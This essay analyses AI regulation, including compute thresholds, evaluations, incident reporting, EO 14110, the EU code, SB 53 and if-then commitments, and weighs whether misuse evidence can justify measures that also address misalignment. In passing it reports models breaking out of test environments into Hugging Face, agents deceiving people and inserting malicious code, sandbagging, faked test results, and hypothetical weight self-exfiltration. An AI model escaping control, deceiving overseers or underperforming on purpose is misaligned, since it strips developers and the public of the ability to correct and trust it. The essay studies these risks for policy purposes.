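# Using the evidence on AI misuse to justify measures that also guard against misalignment

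## Two kinds of AI risk and the measures meant to reduce them

Debates about regulating advanced artificial intelligence (AI) center on two risks, misuse and misalignment. Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for example in a cyberattack or in work on a biological weapon. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals or uses methods that its developers and users did not intend. At worst, misalignment could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, either temporarily or permanently.

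The evidence for misuse has been stronger than the evidence for a catastrophic loss of control. Some supporters of regulation therefore argue for tests, reporting duties and similar measures by citing misuse, and expect the same measures to reduce misalignment risk too. How well this misuse-first strategy works depends on its coverage, meaning the share of misalignment risk that a measure justified by misuse removes.

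### One example of each

In 2023 Matt Korda tested whether a chatbot could teach someone to build a dirty bomb, an ordinary explosive packed with radioactive material, and it produced instructions. Its first answers contained little that Korda could not have found online, but follow-up questions brought more precise estimates and recommendations. Mitt Romney and three other senators described the test in a U.S. Senate (2024) letter on extreme AI risks. If a terrorist had asked the same questions and built the device, that would have been misuse, and the chatbot would have done just what its user wanted.

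One example of misalignment is a case from July 2026, in which OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the models acted on their own and outside their test environment.

An example of loss of control on the scale that worries people has to be invented. A model might copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) onto rented servers in another country and keep working there after the developer shuts down the original. Whether the Hugging Face break-in was a small, temporary version of this depends partly on how one defines loss of control, and people define it differently. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, complains that policymakers have to act without a shared understanding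 of the term. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by its researchers Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), therefore distinguishes degrees of loss of control.

Misalignment can occur without loss of control. A model that fakes its test results is misaligned, but its developer can still switch it off. Misuse and misalignment can also occur in the same event. For example, someone might tell an AI agent to attack a company's network and leave it unsupervised, and the agent might then attack a hospital that the person never meant to target.

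### Why misuse is easier to show

People who argue that misuse is dangerous can point to terrorists, criminal gangs and hostile states. Some of them used chemical weapons or broke into computer networks long before chatbots existed, so there are cases to study and victims to interview. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, contrasts weapons and cyber threats, which have historical precedents, with the risks of autonomous behaviour, which are "entirely novel and lack established assessment frameworks".

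Misuse also breaks down into steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies the weapons risk as intentional, human and linear. In its pathway, a malicious person gets help from a capable model and releases a chemical or biological agent, which kills people. Researchers can test one of these steps without building a weapon. They can give one group of novices a chatbot and another only a search engine, set both the same planning task, and compare the results. The difference is uplift, or how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the tools they already had.

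For catastrophes that start with the AI system itself, Chin finds "a notable lack of concrete, step-by-step processes" leading from today's systems to disaster. A catastrophic loss of control has never happened, so there are no past cases to show how one would unfold. If one did happen, the evidence might come too late to be useful.

Accidents are not inherently harder to study than attacks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that aviation safety concentrates on unintentional failures, and that AI developers are unusual in giving so much attention to misuse. Aviation has a long record of crashes to learn from, while the record of AI accidents is new but growing. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October 2026 the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, was pointing to agents that had escaped their environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people that summer.

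The misuse evidence also has weaknesses. In 2024 the senators offered testimony, agency warnings and laboratory studies, much of it about what AI "could one day" do. They conceded that a determined person could already find much of the biological information online. As late as September 2025, Chin knew of no credible claim that AI models were suggesting previously unknown routes to a biological weapon. The misuse evidence is called stronger here because it has a clearer mechanism and better tests, but when the senators wrote, it did not include a record of AI-assisted catastrophes.

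### How the measures work

A compute threshold attaches legal duties to the amount of computation used to train a model. *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set the threshold at 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single arithmetic step on a computer. A developer can estimate the total in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. Above the threshold, companies had to tell the federal government about the training, who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. Owners of computing clusters had to report any cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, which at full capacity would reach the training threshold in about eleven and a half days. Regulators can apply a compute threshold without agreeing on what makes a model dangerous. However, the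 amount of computation doesn't show what a model can do, and the right threshold changes as training methods improve. The order made one adjustment for content, lowering the threshold to 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, for instance whether it can find and exploit software flaws. Specialists first choose a harmful outcome, such as an attack on a power grid, and work out the steps an attacker would need to take. They turn the steps where AI might help into tasks for the model. Then they try to get the model's best performance by giving it tools, more computing time, better instructions or extra training, since weaker performance would understate the danger. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, testers must be at least as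 skilled as misusers at drawing out this performance, and must reduce the chance of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

In the Frontier Model Forum's account, a company first uses the result to judge whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability that could enable extreme harm without further safeguards. If it has, the company adds safeguards and then judges whether it can acceptably release the model or train it further. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' policies and lists capability thresholds among the elements they share. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when left to choose, which can differ from what it is able to do. The European code treats propensities separately from capabilities, and its list of propensities includes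 "lawlessness" and harmful resistance to having one's goals changed.

Incident-reporting rules require a company to notify a specified authority after something has gone wrong. They define what counts as an incident and set a deadline that runs from when the company learns of its model's involvement. Under the European code, the company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying out its own weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and which model was involved. The company later adds an analysis of the root cause, and must file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California's deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if someone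 is in imminent danger. A near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, doesn't trigger the European deadlines on its own, though it can oblige the company to revise the risk report it files on the model.

Such a duty is meant to ensure that officials hear about an incident from the company before they read about it elsewhere. 高 recounts that after the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, a former European Parliament rapporteur for the EU's AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post.

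### Which risks the rules cover

Executive Order 14110 applied to "dual-use foundation models". These were general-purpose models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition gave three examples of how a model might pose such a risk:

- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
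- "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation", where many different targets could be hit;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The federal definition therefore included evasion of human control from the start, with the same legal standing as weapons and hacking. The reporting duty also reflected this concern. Until official testing guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software exploits, influencing real or virtual events, and a model's ability to replicate itself. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

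Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King kept the order's 10^26 threshold in their April 2024 framework but left out evasion of control. Their letter described the order as focused on weapons and cyber risks. Romney described the framework's aim as "preventing foreign adversaries and bad actors from misusing advanced AI" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Senator Reed's office. Developers would have needed a licence before releasing a model, and the licensing evaluation "would only consider" safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. The oversight body would also have studied new risks and reported on them to Congress, which left limited room to address other dangers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with misalignment, asked for a wider scope in its *Response to Romney,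 Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024).

The framework led to a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which added radiological threats. The bill and the executive order both define red-teaming, or adversarial testing, to include a search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", but the bill's definition covers only findings related to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. It would have excluded a finding that a model had deceived its operators about something unrelated to weapons or hacking. Senators introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed in committee when that Congress ended two weeks later.

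The European code covers the widest range of risks. Every company that signs its safety chapter must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber offence, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control, which it defines as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The code invokes the precautionary principle for risks where the data do not yet allow a complete assessment. Signing is voluntary, but the code is a way to comply with the binding AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations.

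Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce that law by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The code is still in use, and in October the Commission published guidance on one of the code's commitments in *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

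California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025) and remains in force. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the law sets no particular standard but requires large developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. The act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", or evading the control of its developer or user.

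On a plain reading, a cyberattack that a human hacker supervises throughout is not on that list, however much the AI contributes. The legislature's findings mention both "malicious uses and malfunctions", but for cyberattacks the definition focuses mainly on what AI systems do unattended. Large developers must also manage the risks of using a model inside the company, often before release, including the risk that it gets around its overseers.

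| Instrument | Misuse risks covered | Loss of control covered? | Compute threshold | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber operations | Yes, as evasion of human control or oversight | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked January 2025 |
| Romney-Reed-Moran-King framework (2024) | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats | No | 10^26 | Never law; the later bill lapsed |
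| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter (2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Yes, as a risk in its own right | 10^25, set by the AI Act | In use; voluntary, under a binding law |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight | Yes, as evading the developer's or user's control | 10^26 | In force |

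The senators' plan listed fewer dangers than the rules that cover loss of control, but it relied on much the same measures: a compute threshold, notice to the government about training, and tests before release. That similarity is the best reason to take the misuse-first strategy seriously, and also the reason to check what the shorter list leaves out. Can the risk of people misusing AI justify measures that also deal with AI systems acting against human intentions?

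## The case for resting shared measures on misuse

In September 2023 a group of writers debated online whether the world should pause AI development. One favoured a conditional pause, in which developers would stop when tests showed that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability and resume only after showing that the danger would not arise. Another wanted to ban very large models soon, until an international system of regulation existed. The second writer worried about runaway AI but considered misuse an even stronger reason to act immediately.

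The supporter of a conditional pause found this baffling and favored asking only for a ban on systems that pose a great misuse risk, because it is much easier to tell whether people can misuse an AI system than whether the system is misaligned. A conditional measure would also win more support, since most people can accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system. Under a ban on everything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, they would also have to give up systems that may be harmless.

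The ban's supporter answered that nobody can separate the two risks in a general-purpose system. Any model powerful enough for serious misuse would also be powerful enough to set off an uncontrolled rise in AI capability, because both dangers come from the same general ability. The other side disagreed, arguing that a model working against its developers would probably need more ability than one helping a terrorist. It would have to conceal its plans, while a model helping a terrorist can reason openly with its user about how to cause harm. It would also have to manage without a willing human to do the physical work, such as getting a pathogen made and releasing it.

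Both positions give some support to a pause triggered by misuse tests. If the risks are inseparable, the tests identify the models that pose either one. If the ability to assist misuse comes first, the pause starts before models can do much harm on their own. But most of the rules in force let a developer carry on after adding safeguards, so it matters which danger the safeguards address. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents doesn't stop a model from deceiving its developer. A weapons test would also miss a model that is excellent at AI research but poor at biology.

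The original proposal for a conditional pause gave as its sample trigger a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without help, for instance by completing 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability. The proposal didn't rely on misuse. The suggestion to argue from misuse came later, as a way to persuade someone who already thought misuse was urgent.

### The argument in steps

The misuse-first strategy rests on an argument with four steps:

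1. A measure prevents enough misuse to justify its cost, even if the risk from misalignment is zero.
2. The measure changes something that both risks depend on, such as how capable models become before anyone checks them, how little outsiders know about them, or how weakly companies protect them.
3. The measure therefore reduces misalignment risk too.
4. The misuse benefits have already covered the cost, so the protection against misalignment comes free.

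A little algebra shows why this appeals to people who disagree. Let M be the expected loss from misuse, meaning the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability and added up, and let m be the share of M that the measure prevents. Let A be the expected loss from misalignment and a the share of it that the measure prevents, which is the measure's coverage. If the measure costs C, it is worth having when

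mM + aA > C.

When mM alone exceeds C, the inequality holds for any value of A, as long as a is not negative. Someone who thinks A is enormous can therefore vote for the same law as someone who thinks it is zero, without either persuading the other.

The argument fails if the misuse evidence cannot justify the particular measure. If it can, the argument depends mostly on the claim that the two risks have causes in common, and there are good arguments for that claim. The skill of finding software flaws is useful to a criminal gang and would be useful to a model trying to leave its test environment. A government that requires reports on large training runs because it fears biological weapons will know about those runs whether the problem turns out to be misuse or misalignment. Good security keeps thieves from taking a model's weights and removing the training that makes it refuse dangerous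 requests, and some of the same barriers would hinder a model trying to copy itself to outside computers.

None of this establishes how large *a* is. A company can guard its weights well against outside hackers and still give the model wide access to the company's network. Weak security would contribute to both risks, but the measure would have fixed mainly the part that matters for theft.

### Karnofsky's if-then commitments

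Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of conditional safety commitments in 2023 and explained it at length in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, and to delay release or further development if the safeguards aren't ready.

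In his main example, a model trips the wire if its advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Once a model does so, the developer may release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not release the model, or even keep it.

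People can accept such a commitment without agreeing on when the danger will arrive. Someone who expects it soon also expects the safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it is distant, or will never come, expects to pay for little more than testing. C in the inequality therefore looks small to a sceptic, who expects that the expensive safeguards will never come into force. This is probably the best thing about the if-then form, and it makes the first step of the argument easier to satisfy.

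Karnofsky, however, uses the weapons example to explain how the parts of a commitment fit together, not to show that misuse can justify protection against misalignment. He provisionally assumes that the benefits of some version of the commitment would outweigh its drawbacks. Both safeguards in the example are aimed at people, one at users and the other at thieves. He comes closest to the misuse-first strategy when he observes that "many different potential threat models call for similar risk mitigations" and suggests that these would plausibly help against risks nobody has noticed yet. The safeguard he names there is security for model weights, and it would be a stretch to extend the point to filters for weapons questions.

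Karnofsky's next paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), makes the separation plainer. He proposes six tripwires: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyber operations, one for persuasion, and one for AI that can do the work of a top AI company's research teams. For the weapons tripwires, he recommends the same two kinds of safeguard as before. A plan for avoiding and detecting "rogue" AI, meaning a model that seeks power against its developers' wishes, appears only under the tripwire for AI research.

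The argument for that plan is about misalignment rather than terrorism. If AI could automate AI research, progress might speed up dramatically. Training methods would change quickly, which might make models more likely to develop dangerous goals, and the models with those goals might be far more capable than people. Karnofsky, one of the main designers of if-then commitments, makes this argument separately from the one about misuse and admits that it is more speculative. He calls the risk "speculative and highly debatable" but thinks the stakes may justify preparing early. He also disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

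A commitment can instead take misaligned behaviour as its trigger. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a promise made in 2020 to pause if AI showed what looked like deception or misalignment. It argues that models have now done this, or come close, so companies should pause. This trigger targets misalignment directly, but the commitment no longer works as a compromise with sceptics. A sceptic who signed it would face an immediate pause, whereas under Karnofsky's weapons commitment the same person expects to pay for some tests.

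### What happened when a company tried it

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards, mainly to stop people with modest resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

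Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its responsible scaling policy, and his review of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is mixed. He credits the policy with making the company's models much harder to jailbreak, or trick into breaking their rules, on the topics it targeted. That took cooperation between many departments with other priorities, and he doubts it would have happened without a public commitment. He takes this as proof that such a policy can get a company to do safety work it would otherwise neglect. This supports the misuse-first strategy, because a company that has learned to meet one safety deadline may be better at meeting the next.

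However, he expects the jailbreak work itself to bring a wider benefit by improving defences against future misuse. He doesn't claim that it made the models less likely to be misaligned. On security, he worries that Anthropic concentrated on a few measures to protect model weights and underinvested in small, dull improvements that would help against many kinds of threat.

If Karnofsky is right, a misuse commitment can pull effort away from measures that guard against both risks. Staff who spend a year blocking weapons questions can't spend the same year on misalignment, so a company could end up slightly less protected against misalignment than if it had never made the commitment. In that case, the condition that a is not negative would fail. Karnofsky's worry is one insider's impression of one company, and it falls well short of showing that this happened. But the four-step argument doesn't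 allow for the possibility, because it treats the cost as money and ignores the limited number of people at a company who can do this work.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the implied promise to pause unilaterally if safeguards fell behind. It now publishes a roadmap instead, with separate plans for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps the roadmap. Alignment work therefore has its own goals and doesn't depend on what the weapons safeguards achieve.

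### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

People who vote for the same law often have different reasons for doing so. Legal scholars call this an incompletely theorized agreement. Stix and Maas (2021) brought the idea into AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They recommend such agreements when the underlying dispute seems intractable, at least for now, and the parties share a practical problem that they urgently need to address. The parties set the dispute aside and agree on what to do. Stix and Maas credit such agreements with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

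The dispute they meant was between people concerned with near-term harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and people concerned with the long-term dangers of advanced AI. This differs from the split between misuse and misalignment, but one of their examples comes close to it. Some people want researchers to be careful about what they publish because criminals might exploit it or use it to spread misinformation. Others want the same caution because they fear the eventual open development of advanced AI. Both groups could support the same publication norms.

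Stix and Maas also argue from history that experts get more done when they act together. In the 1950s and 1960s, a community of scientists opposed to anti-ballistic missile systems agreed on concrete policy goals, won over officials, and prepared the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in 2003 and, in the view of Stix and Maas, missed a chance to encourage political interest in developing the field responsibly. These cases are suggestive, but a handful of examples can't show how much the unity mattered. The missile scientists also agreed about what they feared, whereas members of a misuse-first coalition may not.

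An agreement of this kind does not require anyone to hide their reasons, which matters because the misuse-first strategy attracts accusations of bad faith. It has other weaknesses, as Stix and Maas acknowledge. It can be brittle, because the parties never worked out where their agreement ends. Suppose a government tests models for their ability to help with biological weapons, and new controls on DNA synthesis then make such weapons almost impossible for amateurs to build. People who supported the tests because of misuse would have little reason to keep funding them. People who had hoped for some protection against misalignment would lose it, without anyone having debated whether that mattered.

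Stix and Maas warn that a community may also rush to agree on policy X when more discussion would have led everyone to prefer policy Y. Here X might be a test of whether a model can help build a weapon, and Y a test that also looks at what the model does when left to choose. Supporters of the misuse-first strategy can reply that they will start with X and add the rest later. That may work, but Stix and Maas also expect AI policy to become more rigid as people settle into particular ways of framing the problem. If lawmakers spend years thinking of AI safety as a matter of terrorists and hackers, adding misalignment later may be harder than including it from the start.

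*AI 2027* expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while *AI as Normal Technology* expects gradual change like that from electricity or the internet. In 2025 the two teams jointly published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. They agree that developers should disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should evaluate models during and after training, that whistleblowers need better protection, and that governments should build up technical expertise.

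This is good evidence that people can agree on measures while disagreeing about almost everything further ahead, but weaker evidence that they need misuse as the common reason. Both groups wrote that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They disagree about how much depends on solving alignment. *AI 2027* considers a solution extremely important for AI that matches or exceeds top humans, because it expects other controls to fail. *AI as Normal Technology* puts more faith in those controls. So the two groups could probably agree on audits and reports, but would have more trouble agreeing on how much extra to spend on misalignment.

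### The price of extra coverage

Karnofsky's test is whether a safeguard's reduction in expected damage outweighs its downsides, including delays to useful products. An invented example shows what happens when someone applies this test to a whole package of safeguards but forgets to test each part.

Suppose a law requires developers to test models for hacking ability before release, at a cost of $10 billion. The expected loss from misuse is $100 billion, and the law cuts it by 15%, which saves $15 billion, or $5 billion more than the law costs. The law also cuts the expected loss from misalignment, A, by 5%. Nobody knows how large A is, but the law would save more than it costs even if A were zero.

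Now someone proposes a redesign that would also require developers to run a propensity evaluation. This costs $3 billion more and does nothing about misuse, but it raises the cut in A from 5% to 20%. The whole package still passes on misuse alone, because it costs $13 billion and saves $15 billion. But the extra $3 billion buys only a further cut of 15% of A, so the redesign is worth adding only if 0.15A is more than $3 billion, which means A must be more than $20 billion.

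| Expected misalignment loss, A ($ billion) | Net benefit of the original law ($ billion) | Net benefit with the redesign ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 20 | 6 | 6 |
| 100 | 10 | 22 |

A legislator who thinks A is zero should vote for the redesigned law if the only alternative is no law, since it still comes out $2 billion ahead. If the original is also on offer, the same legislator should choose it. The misuse savings are large enough to cover the redesign, but they aren't a reason to pay for it. The original's free protection against misalignment is worth 5% of A, and anyone who wants the other 15% has to argue about misalignment. A legislator who avoids that argument by designing the law for misuse alone will also end up with the original, which gives up $12 billion if A is really $100 billion.

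The misuse case still makes the redesign easier to justify, though its supporters also need an argument about misalignment. If they had to justify the full $13 billion by the redesign's effect on misalignment, a 20% cut would be worth the money only if A were above $65 billion. Because the benefit against misuse already justifies the cost of the original law, they need to show only that A is above $20 billion.

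This argument might not be very hard to win. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper cites an estimate that COVID-19 reduced world output by $13.8 trillion. If a misalignment disaster would do that much damage, a probability of about one in 700 over the period the law's costs cover would make its expected cost $20 billion. Someone who finds human extinction far-fetched could still accept that probability.

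The coverage figure may be harder to defend. Propensity evaluations are newer than tests of hacking ability, and a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere. If the redesign raised the cut in misalignment losses to only 8%, it would save an additional 3% of A. It would then be worth its $3 billion only if A exceeded $100 billion, which is as much as the entire expected loss from misuse.

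## The charge that the misuse case is a pretext

If a campaigner fears misalignment but argues for a law by citing the risk of terrorism, opponents may say that terrorism is a pretext. A pretext is a stated reason that is not the real reason and would not by itself justify the measure. Critics of AI regulation have made similar accusations since at least 2023, although they disagree about what the real reason is.

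The best-known version came from David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that a company shapes regulation to its own advantage. A year earlier, in a letter to the RAND Corporation, a think tank, Senator Ted Cruz had accused the Biden administration of treating AI regulation as "a new opportunity to spy on Americans and restrict speech" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

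Accusations of this kind tend to run three claims together:

- The people proposing a measure are hiding their real motive.
- The evidence about misuse would not justify the measure by itself.
- The measure goes further than preventing misuse requires.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. A lobbyist with a hidden motive may have excellent evidence, and a sincere official may write a rule that is far too broad. The claims also need different kinds of proof. Grant records may reveal something about motives, but they can't show whether a chatbot helps people make anthrax.

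### The bioterrorism papers

In late 2023 a critic published an online essay about the evidence that openly released AI models, which anyone can download and modify, would help bioterrorists. The essay began with *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a GovAI paper that argued some highly capable models are too dangerous to release openly. The critic checked the paper's citations on biological risk and found no good evidence behind any of them.

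The critic asked whether a model could tell people anything they couldn't easily find in textbooks or online, and whether lack of knowledge was a serious obstacle to making a biological weapon. For atomic bombs, the main obstacle is probably obtaining refined uranium, so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks.

In the experiment that policy papers cited most, researchers asked three groups of students without graduate training in science to use chatbots to find out how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four possible pathogens and outlined how someone might obtain them. But no group tried the same task with only a search engine, so the experiment couldn't show that chatbots made it easier. Participants in a follow-up study used a version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, with its safeguards removed. They found several, but not all, of the steps for obtaining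 the 1918 influenza virus, and this study also had no comparison group. Other citations led to Anthropic's short public summary of more than 150 hours of testing with biosecurity experts, but the summary didn't include the underlying data.

Much of this work came from organisations with grants from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving. GovAI had received at least $5 million, and SecureBio, which employed two of the student experiment's authors, about $1.4 million. The critic considered two explanations. One was that the foundation sincerely wanted to know the answer, the researchers neglected to include a control group, and policy writers then overstated the results. The other was that the foundation wanted a ban on open models and paid for papers that policy writers could cite. The critic accepted that the real explanation might lie between the two, but doubted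 that such research was meant to find the truth, since none of the published experiments could have shown that open models were harmless.

An author of the follow-up study conceded much of the criticism in a reply. The author agreed that adding a group that used a search engine would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and said the team had discussed including one and decided against it. The author also agreed that the results did not show that existing open models made bioterrorism easier for non-experts, but stood by the warning about future models, arguing that a capable model works like a cheap tutor who can explain experimental design and help when something goes wrong. Other commenters pointed out that GovAI's paper hadn't called for a ban on existing models. Its authors wrote in a footnote that they were not claiming those models were already too risky.

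The replies about motive weakened the essay more. Someone who had worked for another of the foundation's grantees for a year and a half could recall only one project that the foundation might have initiated. Another commenter pointed to research funded by Open Philanthropy that reached the opposite conclusion, that AI is not an important contributor to biological risk and that restricting access to it is not an effective remedy.

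The foundation may instead have thought it likely, on general grounds, that capable models would help terrorists, and paid for early tests so that researchers would be ready for later models. The papers then gave the impression that the tests had found a danger in existing models. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have lied, and it fits the facts at least as well as a plan to manufacture citations.

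The essay was largely right about the evidence available in 2023, before there were uplift studies with proper control groups, but it did not establish a hidden motive. The suspected aim was a ban on open models, which a person could favor because of misuse, misalignment or both.

### RAND and the executive order

Politico published two investigations of Open Philanthropy's influence in late 2023. The October article found that the foundation was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). Three senators helping then-Majority Leader Chuck Schumer with AI legislation each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related issue. A fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come directly from OpenAI.

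This was legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay for staff on loan to the government. Politico's sources objected to the conflict of interest, and critics feared that the fellows' network would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain technology companies sooner. These critics objected to the concern with long-term risks itself, which the network made little effort to hide, so their complaint differs from the charge that the fellows disguised misalignment as misuse.

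The December article came closer to the charge of pretext, because it concerned the reporting rules in Executive Order 14110. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) summarises Politico's finding that RAND helped draft the order in the same year that Open Philanthropy gave it more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity. Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee letter adds that, according to Politico, RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting rules. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. The partisan site Liberty Nation quotes an AI researcher who told Politico that RAND had become an "influence operation" because it had proposed key provisions instead of helping officials carry out their own priorities.

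Cruz also observes in his letter that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress. This is good evidence that RAND influenced the order, but poor evidence of concealment. The official testified on 19 September 2023, about six weeks before Biden signed the order, so anyone interested could have found out what RAND wanted. The order also listed evasion of human control next to weapons and cyberattacks, so its drafters did not hide any worry about misalignment behind the other two. The reporting does support the narrower complaint that people outside government had little chance to learn who was drafting the rules and who was paying the drafters.

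Cruz also overstated the order's reach. He wrote that it let officials monitor every company developing an AI model, or even considering it, but the duty to report on training applied only above the compute threshold. He called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). His description had some basis, since Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. In 2025 Moskovitz moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

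The Washington Examiner also obtained government documents about Jason Matheny, who now runs RAND. While working in the Biden White House, Matheny hired Benjamin Buchanan from a Georgetown University research centre. Matheny had founded the centre, and Open Philanthropy had given it $97 million. Buchanan later helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic then urged the Trump administration to keep. Buchanan replied that he had complied with every ethics rule, had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and had entered government under a law that Trump has also used.

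The newspaper also cautions that donors often choose people who already agree with them, and this caution applies to most of the reporting on this network. If Moskovitz funds researchers who worry about AI, and they then recommend rules for AI, the grants may have made their views more prominent without changing them. It's fair to object that this gives a rich donor more say than other citizens, but it doesn't make the researchers insincere.

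### Sacks and Anthropic

Sacks was responding to a piece by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted by 404 Media). Clark is an odd target for the charge that misuse is a cover for misalignment, because he was openly expressing fear of the technology itself. But Sacks was making a broader charge. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, takes the core claim to be that the whole conversation about AI safety, including fear of both hackers and rogue models, is a commercial tactic.

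Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman took Anthropic's side (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

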